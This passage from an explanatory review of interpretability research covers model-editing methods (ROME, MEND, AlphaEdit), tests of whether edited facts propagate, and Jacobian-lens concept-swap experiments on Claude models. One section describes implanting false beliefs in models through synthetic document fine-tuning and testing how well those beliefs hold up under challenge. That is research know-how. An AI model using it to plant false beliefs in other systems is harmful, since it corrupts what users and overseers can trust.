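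The strictest version of the experiment recorded the change from a neutral prompt, such as "Tell me about X", and added it to both questions. This reduced the selective error in 60 to 83 of 99 groups of questions, depending on the model, and worked better than random changes or changes for other entities. Because both questions received the same change, if each moved towards its own answer, that must come from how its later computations read the change. But the change carried everything that differs between the two entities, so these computations could have been looking up one new identity or copying separate new answers.

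## Changed facts and whether their consequences follow

In the experiments in the previous section, researchers edited activations during a run. They can also change a fact in the model's weights, then ask ordinary questions whose answers should change with it. Suppose a researcher makes a model answer that Angela Merkel is a citizen of Japan. If the model uses one record of her citizenship for every question that depends on it, it should now also say that her country's currency is the yen.

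This test needs only the model's answers, so researchers can run it on thousands of facts. Its results are harder to interpret than those from editing an activation. This is because a weight edit changes a component that produces the representation rather than the representation itself, and it may miss other components that produce the same fact.

### What a direct edit alters

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single matrix in one MLP. They chose where to edit by *causal tracing*, which meant adding noise to the subject's name until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restoring one activation at a time to see which brought the answer back. In GPT-2 XL, the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name mattered most.

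An MLP's second matrix, W, turns the activity of its neurons, k, into the output Wk. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which k is the key and Wk the value:

1. To find the key k\*, run the subject's name after many short random texts and average the neurons' activity at its last token.
2. To find the new value v\*, search for an MLP output at that token that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Angela Merkel is a".
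3. Replace W with

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C records how strongly the neurons are active together in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key, the output changes in proportion to that key's overlap with k\*. If C is the identity matrix and k\* = (1, 0), the output for the key (0.2, 1) changes by a fifth as much as the output for k\*, and the output for (0, 1) doesn't change.

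Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements. After an edit to GPT-J, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was still more likely in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before the edit. Some consequences of the edits also followed. For example, after an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

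### Which answers should change

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, set out criteria for which other answers an edit should change. Here is how that approach applies to an edit that moves Merkel's citizenship from Germany to Japan:

| Question | Before | After | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Dorothea Merkel's citizenship | German | Japanese | same person under another name |
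| Currency of the country she is a citizen of | euro | yen | depends on the new country |
| Official language of that country | German | Japanese | depends on the new country |
| Citizenship of Joachim Sauer's wife | German | Japanese | reaches Merkel through her husband |
| Her mother tongue | German | German | citizenship doesn't determine it |
| Her husband | Joachim Sauer | Joachim Sauer | unrelated to citizenship |
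| Her husband's citizenship | German | German | the edit concerns only her |
| Germany's currency | euro | euro | a fact about Germany, not Merkel |

The two questions about language would expose an edit that simply promoted everything Japanese.

Some consequences of a changed fact are unclear. If Merkel were a Japanese citizen, she could not have become chancellor of Germany, so perhaps she never held the office, or perhaps she changed citizenship after holding it. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by writing rules by hand for 54 relations, specifying which other relations depend on each one.

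### Early results

The RippleEdits benchmark contains thousands of edits with about 19 to 27 questions each. The scores include only edits that changed the direct answer and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Averaged over all the criteria, the editing methods scored between 38% and 66%. The methods did well when the question used another name for the subject, but much worse on most other criteria. ROME on GPT-2 scored about 38% on both kinds of two-step question, where the edited fact is either the first step or the second.

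ROME also scored only 37.6% on facts about the subject that should have stayed the same. The edit had evidently disturbed much more than one attribute. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, only 20.5% were cases where the model still gave the old answer. In the rest it declined to answer or wrote something wrong or irrelevant. An untouched second store should produce the old answer, so most of these failures look more like damage. (The sample may understate the share of old answers among questions that should have changed, because on the others the old answer counts as correct.)

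They also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing any weights. For LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. So the model could work out many of the consequences, but the weight edit didn't supply the fact in a form those computations used.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, concentrated on chains of two to four facts. If Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister, for instance, the answer to who is married to the prime minister should change as well. Each chain came with three phrasings of the question, and one right answer was enough. The results for GPT-J were:

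| Changes and method | Recalls every fact in the chain | Answers the chained question | Answers it after writing out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented changes, before editing | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Invented changes, ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| Real changes, before editing | 100% | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| Real changes, ROME | 97.7% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| Real changes, MEND | 98.5% | 16.0% | 38.2% |

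MEND trains a second network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a change to the original model's weights. Even before editing, GPT-J failed on most chains of facts, although it knew each fact, and it did far worse after editing. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the editing methods hard-code new facts instead of integrating them.

They got better results with MeLLo, a method that doesn't change the model's weights. It keeps the changed facts in an external list, has the model split the question into steps, and checks each answer against the list. With GPT-3.5, it correctly answered 52.1% of the questions with invented changes and 91.1% of those with real ones. This is a practical way to update a model, but it doesn't show how the model stores facts, because the new fact reaches each step as text.

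### When "A is B" doesn't give "B is A"

Meng and colleagues noted that ROME's edits work in one direction. Linking the Space Needle to Seattle doesn't also link Seattle to the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that ordinary training has the same limitation. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, with 30 paraphrases of each:

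| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the training text gave the name before the description, prompting the model with the description didn't make the correct name more likely than a random one. Larger models and more paraphrases didn't help, nor did training on other facts stated in both orders.

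Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about celebrities' parents. It named a parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data, and Pfeiffer's name probably appears there far less often than Cruise's.

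The invented facts show that training can teach a model to answer a question but not its reverse. A lookup table of the kind ROME assumes would behave this way, because the description produces a different key from the name. After this training, the model has no usable record for the reverse question, so we cannot say that it holds two copies of the fact. GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the one-way link is in what training stores rather than in what the model can do with a fact already in its activations.

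The failure depends on how the model learns. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which was trained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Fine-tuning Llama with a different objective raised its accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. But this supplies the missing direction during training, so the model may learn two associations instead of one that works both ways.

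### Facts implanted through documents

Newer work has had more success with *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on many generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that all assume the new fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they used 40,000 documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

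One false fact was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model would use this fact in related tasks, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Facts implanted through documents generally affected answers in all three kinds of task, though some facts that contradicted basic knowledge did not. Prompting also worked on these tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly, and training it on more rewordings of each fact didn't reliably help.

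The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit. It links a short subject to a short object, so Slocum and colleagues had to break detailed stories into single sentences, often with long, awkward subjects. But the size of the change to each matrix probably doesn't explain why direct editing did worse. Training on documents still implanted facts strongly when the researchers limited each matrix update to rank one, as in ROME, provided they trained for ten passes instead of one.

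The researchers also tested whether the facts survived being challenged. They told each model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Most facts from documents survived, but those given in the prompt often did not. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines the two methods by training models on documents that match facts stated in the prompt. This produces stronger beliefs than prompting alone, but they still give way under sustained pressure.

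Even training on documents doesn't always replace the old fact. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The two tasks evidently didn't both depend on a single record that the training had overwritten.

### Where the edit enters

Editing a fact can leave its consequence unchanged even when the model has no separate stores, because the edit may come too late to affect the consequence. Suppose a model writes Merkel's citizenship into the residual stream at layer 5. One computation reads this record at layer 10 to find the currency, and another reads it at layer 20 to state her citizenship. An edit at layer 15 changes only the second answer, because the first computation has already read the record.

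ROME can miss a reader in other ways too. A question about "Joachim Sauer's wife" never mentions Merkel, so the model may identify her only after the edited layer, in which case the MLP there never receives her key. When asked for the currency of her country, the model may retrieve "Japan" too late for the layers that would normally look up facts about Japan. Mozer and colleagues described this problem of depth, which would explain why writing out the steps helped in *MQuAKE*. Once the model has written "Rishi Sunak", the early layers can process his name like any other token. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests this more directly by separating questions by whether the edited fact is the first or second step and varying which layers receive the edit.

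*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a further reason for caution. It compares where causal tracing located 652 facts that GPT-J knew with how well ROME could change them at different layers. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, success was slightly lower for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

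They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at other layers. If so, ROME may change the direct answer but leave the original record intact, and other computations could still read that record before the override or by another route. A low score on RippleEdits or MQuAKE is therefore good evidence that the edit missed some computations that should use the fact. It does little to show that the unedited model kept separate copies.

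The evidence is also ambiguous when the consequences do follow, because training on thousands of varied documents can change weights throughout the model and so could update several separate stores at once. Slocum and colleagues found that variety was essential. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, paraphrases of a single description changed answers to direct questions about as well as varied documents did, but changed answers to indirect questions much less. We would expect this if different questions drew on different stores, each needing its own training. But the paraphrases may instead have changed only late computations that produce the direct answer.

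A researcher could test this by copying the activations at the subject's name from the model trained on paraphrases into the original model. If the original model then gave the new direct answer, the training must have changed the activations at the name, and not just how later layers process them. If the indirect answers still didn't change, that would be much better evidence that they depend on something else.

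## Countries, languages and line lengths in Claude models

Editing activations avoids much of the ambiguity of editing weights. The most direct test of sharing in a large language model makes the same activation edit under several questions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic production model, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one case, they found the pattern of activity that represents France, then replaced France with China inside the model, using the same edit each time, and checked its answers about the country's capital, language and continent.

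### The Jacobian lens

They used a method called the *Jacobian lens*. It measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects what the model is likely to write, at that point or later in the text, averaged over many contexts. Let h_ℓ(t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and let h_final(t′) be the stream after the last layer at position t′. The lens averages the slopes that connect the two:

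J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t) over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 prompts

If w is a token's row in the model's output matrix, passing it back through J_ℓ gives the token a vector at layer ℓ:

v = J_ℓᵀ w

The dot product v · h_ℓ then estimates how strongly the activation disposes the model to write that token, now or later. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words for each layer and position. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

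Hernandez and colleagues averaged slopes over examples of a single relation, whereas the Jacobian lens averages them over ordinary text of all kinds. Suppose a step along one direction raises the logit of "France" by about 1 in every context, while a step along another raises it by 5 in half of contexts and lowers it by 5 in the rest. The lens detects the first direction but misses the second, because its effects average to zero. The lens's vector for "France" therefore leaves out any representation of the country that has no consistent effect on whether the model writes the word.

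The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers and show the next token in the last few. Gurnee and colleagues concentrate on the layers in between, from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. They call the set of activations that are sums of a few lens vectors, usually up to 25, *J-space*. The part of an activation that lies in J-space accounts for less than a tenth of its variance.

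### Exchanging two concepts

To swap a source concept for a target, the researchers work out how much of each lens vector, v_s and v_t, the activation contains. They then exchange these two amounts, c_s and c_t:

h′ = h + α (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

If the activation contains 5 units of "France" and 1 of "China", a swap with α = 1 leaves 1 unit of "France" and 5 of "China". At double strength (α = 2), it leaves −3 units of "France" and 9 of "China". The rest of the activation stays the same.

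Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that, like this one, have an unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the right new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "spider" vector might already contain some of the answer "8", which would make these results less interesting. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. The model therefore seems to use "spider" before it has worked out the number of legs.

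### One swap under several questions

Each of those prompts asked only one question about its hidden concept. To test whether different questions use the same representation, Gurnee and colleagues chose four categories of concept and wrote four questions for each. Each category had four concepts, which give twelve ordered pairs to swap. Testing every pair on its category's four questions made 192 trials. They applied each swap the same way for every question, at every token position and across a band of middle layers. A trial succeeded if the model's top prediction became the answer that fitted the new concept.

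| Category | Successes at normal strength |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96, mostly months |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| All | 76 of 192 |

At double strength, 101 of the 192 trials succeeded. When a swap failed, the model usually gave the right answer for the original concept, and the answer for the new concept often appeared further down its ranking.

Swaps worked best when the original concept was strongly present, as measured by the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's lens vector. This similarity was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The pattern is partly a result of the swap formula, since the size of the edit depends on c_s − c_t, the difference between the amounts of the two concepts. If an activation contains 0.3 units of one concept and 0.1 of the other, swapping them barely changes the activation. A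 failed swap of a weakly present concept is therefore poor evidence that the questions use separate records. The teleportation edit in the taxi network differed in that it always added the same amount.

A small difference between c_s and c_t might also explain some of the failures with animals. After the model read the single word "shark", its J-space already contained "whale" and "fish". If the target is already active, exchanging c_s and c_t has less effect.

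Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of a number may not line up with the lens vector for that word. Another of their experiments somewhat supports the first explanation. On "(4+17)*2+7=", the model computes 21 and then 42 on the way to 49. Swapping 21 for 63 made the model much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Swapping 42 for 63 made 70 more likely, which is 63 + 7. But swapping 4 or 17, which appear in the prompt, had essentially no effect. So the lens vectors can work for numbers the model has computed, even when they fail for numbers it has only read.

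For other concepts, the vectors are clearly the problem. The lens has one vector per token, so it has none for a name like Tchaikovsky, which spans several tokens. The researchers built substitute vectors from the model's average activation just before it would write a given word. When they asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with these vectors changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Making the swap with the lens vectors for the names' first tokens did not change the answer that way.

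### What the country swaps establish

The successful swaps are good evidence that the answers depend on the country's identity. An edit that only promoted the word "China" would not produce "Beijing" or "Asia". The swap also leaves most of the activation unchanged. If early layers had already stored "Paris", "French" and "Europe" in separate directions, those answers should mostly have survived the swap. At least at the start of the edited band, later computations must be retrieving facts about whichever country is represented. After that, the model could still store the results as a bundle of answers.

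*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, reports that the answer to a fourth question, about the currency, also changed correctly, from the euro to the yuan. Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion there, arguing that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer.

That doesn't follow, as the toy model of two copies shows. If both copies make the model more likely to write "France", the lens vector for "France" will include both of their directions, because the lens combines everything that has this effect. A swap along that vector changes both copies, and so both answers. The swap also acts at every token position and in many layers, so it has more chances to change several copies at once.

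One of the paper's experiments suggests that versions of a concept in different layers have different readers. The model read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country described or a different country. Removing the "France" vector from the later middle layers made the model less likely to answer "France" in both cases. Removing it from the earlier middle layers left the model largely able to name the country described, but made it about five times as likely to answer "France" when it was supposed to name a different one. The results cover 63 items of this kind. Avoiding a word therefore depends on an earlier version of the concept that is largely unnecessary for naming it, and a swap across the whole band would hide this difference.

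The number of readers is also uncertain. If Claude has subject heads like those in Pythia-2.8b, one computation could promote "Beijing", "Asia" and "Chinese" together, and the question would determine which of them ends up most probable. Four correct answers show four uses of the country, but all four could depend on the same reader.

### Other routes to the answer

Most of what a model represents about a concept lies outside the J-space, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the part outside it could supply the answer instead. They used 90 prompts with an unstated intermediate concept, such as China. For each concept, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the resulting direction into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance, and a part outside it.

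Swapping the inside part changed the answer correctly in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the lens vectors. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, but only 6% when the concept's J-space component was held at its normal value. The outside part can therefore affect the answer, but mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. This is much better evidence against a bypass than the country swaps, though each prompt asked only one question.

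It is unclear whether the model needs the J-space to complete a simple prompt about a named country, such as "The capital of France is". The researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this over a wide band of layers, accuracy fell to near zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step but hardly changed on multiple-choice questions. Scores also fell a long way on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions where the model has to produce the answer itself. If the model still answered "Paris" with the "France" vector removed, information about the country would be reaching the answer by another route, and the successful swaps would have worked by outweighing that route.

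### Naming a language and writing in it

The swap of a passage's language comes closer to the missing test for copies, which is to look for an edit that changes one answer but not another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and swapped that language for another at the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage swapped to French, the results were:

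| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | yes | yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. Yet "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all six tasks.

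The first four answers are evidence that the model uses one shared record for several tasks. The edit covered only the question, a narrower site than in the country test. The other two answers show that this record can change while the model still writes Spanish and detects a change of language, so it must have some other source for the language in those tasks.

That source might be the same kind of representation at a different position. The researchers didn't edit the passage, so attention heads could still read its language there, and only the passage shows whether a French sentence interrupts it. Swapping the language at the passage's tokens would test this. If the model still continued in Spanish, it would be much clearer that writing a language and naming it rely on different representations, rather than on one kind at different positions.

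Another experiment separated the two representations without an edit. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens. But the reading of a probe trained on real code, with its J-space part removed, hardly changed, whereas real Python shifted it by several standard deviations. The same pattern held for tense, parts of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each. An input can thus change one representation and leave the other nearly unchanged, which should be possible if they are copies. However, the imagined language and the code's actual language are different facts, so it would be useful for the model to represent them separately.

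### Where to break a line

Researchers know more about the other representation in the case of line length. In text with a fixed width, like an old printed email, a new line starts whenever the next word would cross the margin. To predict the break, a model needs the number of characters so far in the current line, the width of the lines, and the length of the next word. None of these is given explicitly in the input.

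*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Attention heads in the early layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The running count lies along a curve in a small subspace of the residual stream, where similar counts have similar vectors. The line width lies along another curve.

The model compares the two with attention heads that the paper calls *boundary heads*. The query and key weights of such a head turn one curve relative to the other, so that the head attends most strongly to an earlier line break when the count is a certain distance short of the width. A simplified version with circles shows how. Suppose each character is worth 4 degrees, so a width of 50 sits at 200 degrees and a count of 45 at 180. A head that turns counts forward by 20 degrees gives the pair a score of

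cos(200° − 180° − 20°) = 1

which is the maximum. At a count of 30, the score is only cos(200° − 120° − 20°) = 0.5. This head responds most when five characters remain, and a head with a different rotation would respond most at some other distance. Together, several such heads estimate the remaining space more precisely than one could. Later layers represent this estimate and the length of the next word along directions nearly at right angles, where a simple threshold separates words that fit from words that don't.

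The boundary heads are several mechanically distinct readers of the count, but they all serve one function. Gurnee and colleagues tested two more uses of a count in Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to state the length of a line, or to give the first letter of that length, and compared these questions with simply continuing the text. At every token position, they swapped each number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. In one passage, this gave:

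| Task | Positions where the lens shows a number | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | none | breaks at about the right column | the same |
| State the length | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give its first letter | more than 20 | F | S |

Across eleven passages, both answers reliably followed the swap, but the line break did not. The first letter is the more interesting answer because the model has to use the number without writing it.

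The unchanged line break is less informative than it looks, because the lens shows no numbers when the model is only continuing the text, which leaves the swap almost nothing to exchange. But the model still broke the line in the right place without those numbers, so it must represent the count in another form, probably one like the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though that is a different model. A more demanding test would have the model report the count and continue the text in the same run, so that both forms were present during the swap.

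The result also doesn't show that the model counts twice. It may copy the number from the curve into the J-space only when a question requires it. The process that makes this copy would then be another reader of the curve, and an error in the curve would affect both the line break and the stated length. Editing the J-space can't test for this, because changing a copy doesn't change its source. Researchers would have to edit the curve and check whether the line break and the stated length both change.

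### How strongly the weights respond

The swaps test a few chosen questions. Gurnee and colleagues also looked in the weights for signs that many components read lens vectors. They first passed a vector of length 1 through the next layer's MLP and divided the length of the output by the median for random directions. For lens vectors, this ratio, the *gain*, was close to 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle layers and fell again near the end. It stayed near 1 throughout for the directions that individual MLP neurons write to.

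A high gain could come from only a few neurons, so the researchers also compared each neuron's input weights with directions from a sparse autoencoder. They sorted these directions into six equal groups, according to how sharply each one pointed to a few words when read through the lens. If neurons had no preference, each group would contain the best match for about 17% of them. In the early part of the middle layers, the sharpest group contained the best match for up to 42% of neurons, and the least sharp group for 6%. This is better evidence that many neurons read the sharper directions, though a close match doesn't show that a neuron's response affects an answer.

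The way the lens selects its vectors accounts for some of the gain. Suppose the later layers stretch one axis of a two-dimensional space by a factor of 10 and leave the other alone. For an output direction w = (1, 1), the lens vector is

v = Jᵀw = (10, 1)

This points within 6 degrees of the stretched axis, although w favoured neither axis. Lens vectors therefore tend to point in directions that later layers respond to strongly, whatever their word, while random directions do not. A fairer control would pass random output directions back through the same matrix and measure their gain. The autoencoder's directions avoid part of this problem because it learned them without the lens, but the researchers still used the lens to sort them.

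The researchers looked for attention heads that carry lens vectors from one position to another without mixing them up. A good relay should write a strong signal, and its output for "France" should resemble "France" more than "China" or any other word. The researchers used W_OV, the matrix that determines what a head writes for each vector it reads, to score every head in the middle layers on both properties, and selected the top 1%. They then selected heads in the same way for other sets of directions, and those heads relayed their own directions much less well than the first group relayed lens vectors. One of these sets was the lens vectors after a random rotation, which preserves the angles between them but breaks their relation to the model's weights.

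When the researchers disabled the selected relay heads, only 67% of the top 25 words in the lens stayed there in the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they disabled random heads from the same layers. But the model's top prediction for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, against 2% for the random heads. The researchers also added a concept's vector to the user's message and asked the model what thought it detected. It named the concept 54% of the time with all its heads working and 9% with the relays disabled, while disabling random heads didn't lower the rate. So the relays matter when a later answer depends on a concept from earlier in the text. The experiment doesn't measure how many computations read the concept once it arrives.

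### Broadcasting in brains and transformers

The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes selected information available to many specialised processes through a *global workspace*. Anthropic invited comments from two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, Dehaene and Naccache. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they find the parallel convincing in two respects that concern sharing: many later computations can use the same J-space representation, and the broad connections of its directions resemble the long-range connections they proposed for workspace neurons.

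They also point to differences between the brain and the J-space. The theory predicts that the brain has neurons specialised for this role, but the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. The J-space also seems to hold more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. About 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, though Dehaene and Naccache note that many may be facets of one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them across all the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer. A count of active vectors therefore overstates how many separate facts the J-space holds.

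The most important difference for sharing is that the brain's connections form loops, so the workspace can send information back to the circuits that first extracted it. A transformer's later layers can't correct its earlier ones. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers may partly substitute for these loops. This lets a model refine a fact from layer to layer, but it doesn't keep the earlier and later versions consistent.

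In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, uses a model with public weights to independently replicate some of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic has also released code for the lens. With an open model, other researchers could repeat the country swap at one position and one layer at a time, and look for a change that makes the capital Beijing but leaves the continent as Europe.
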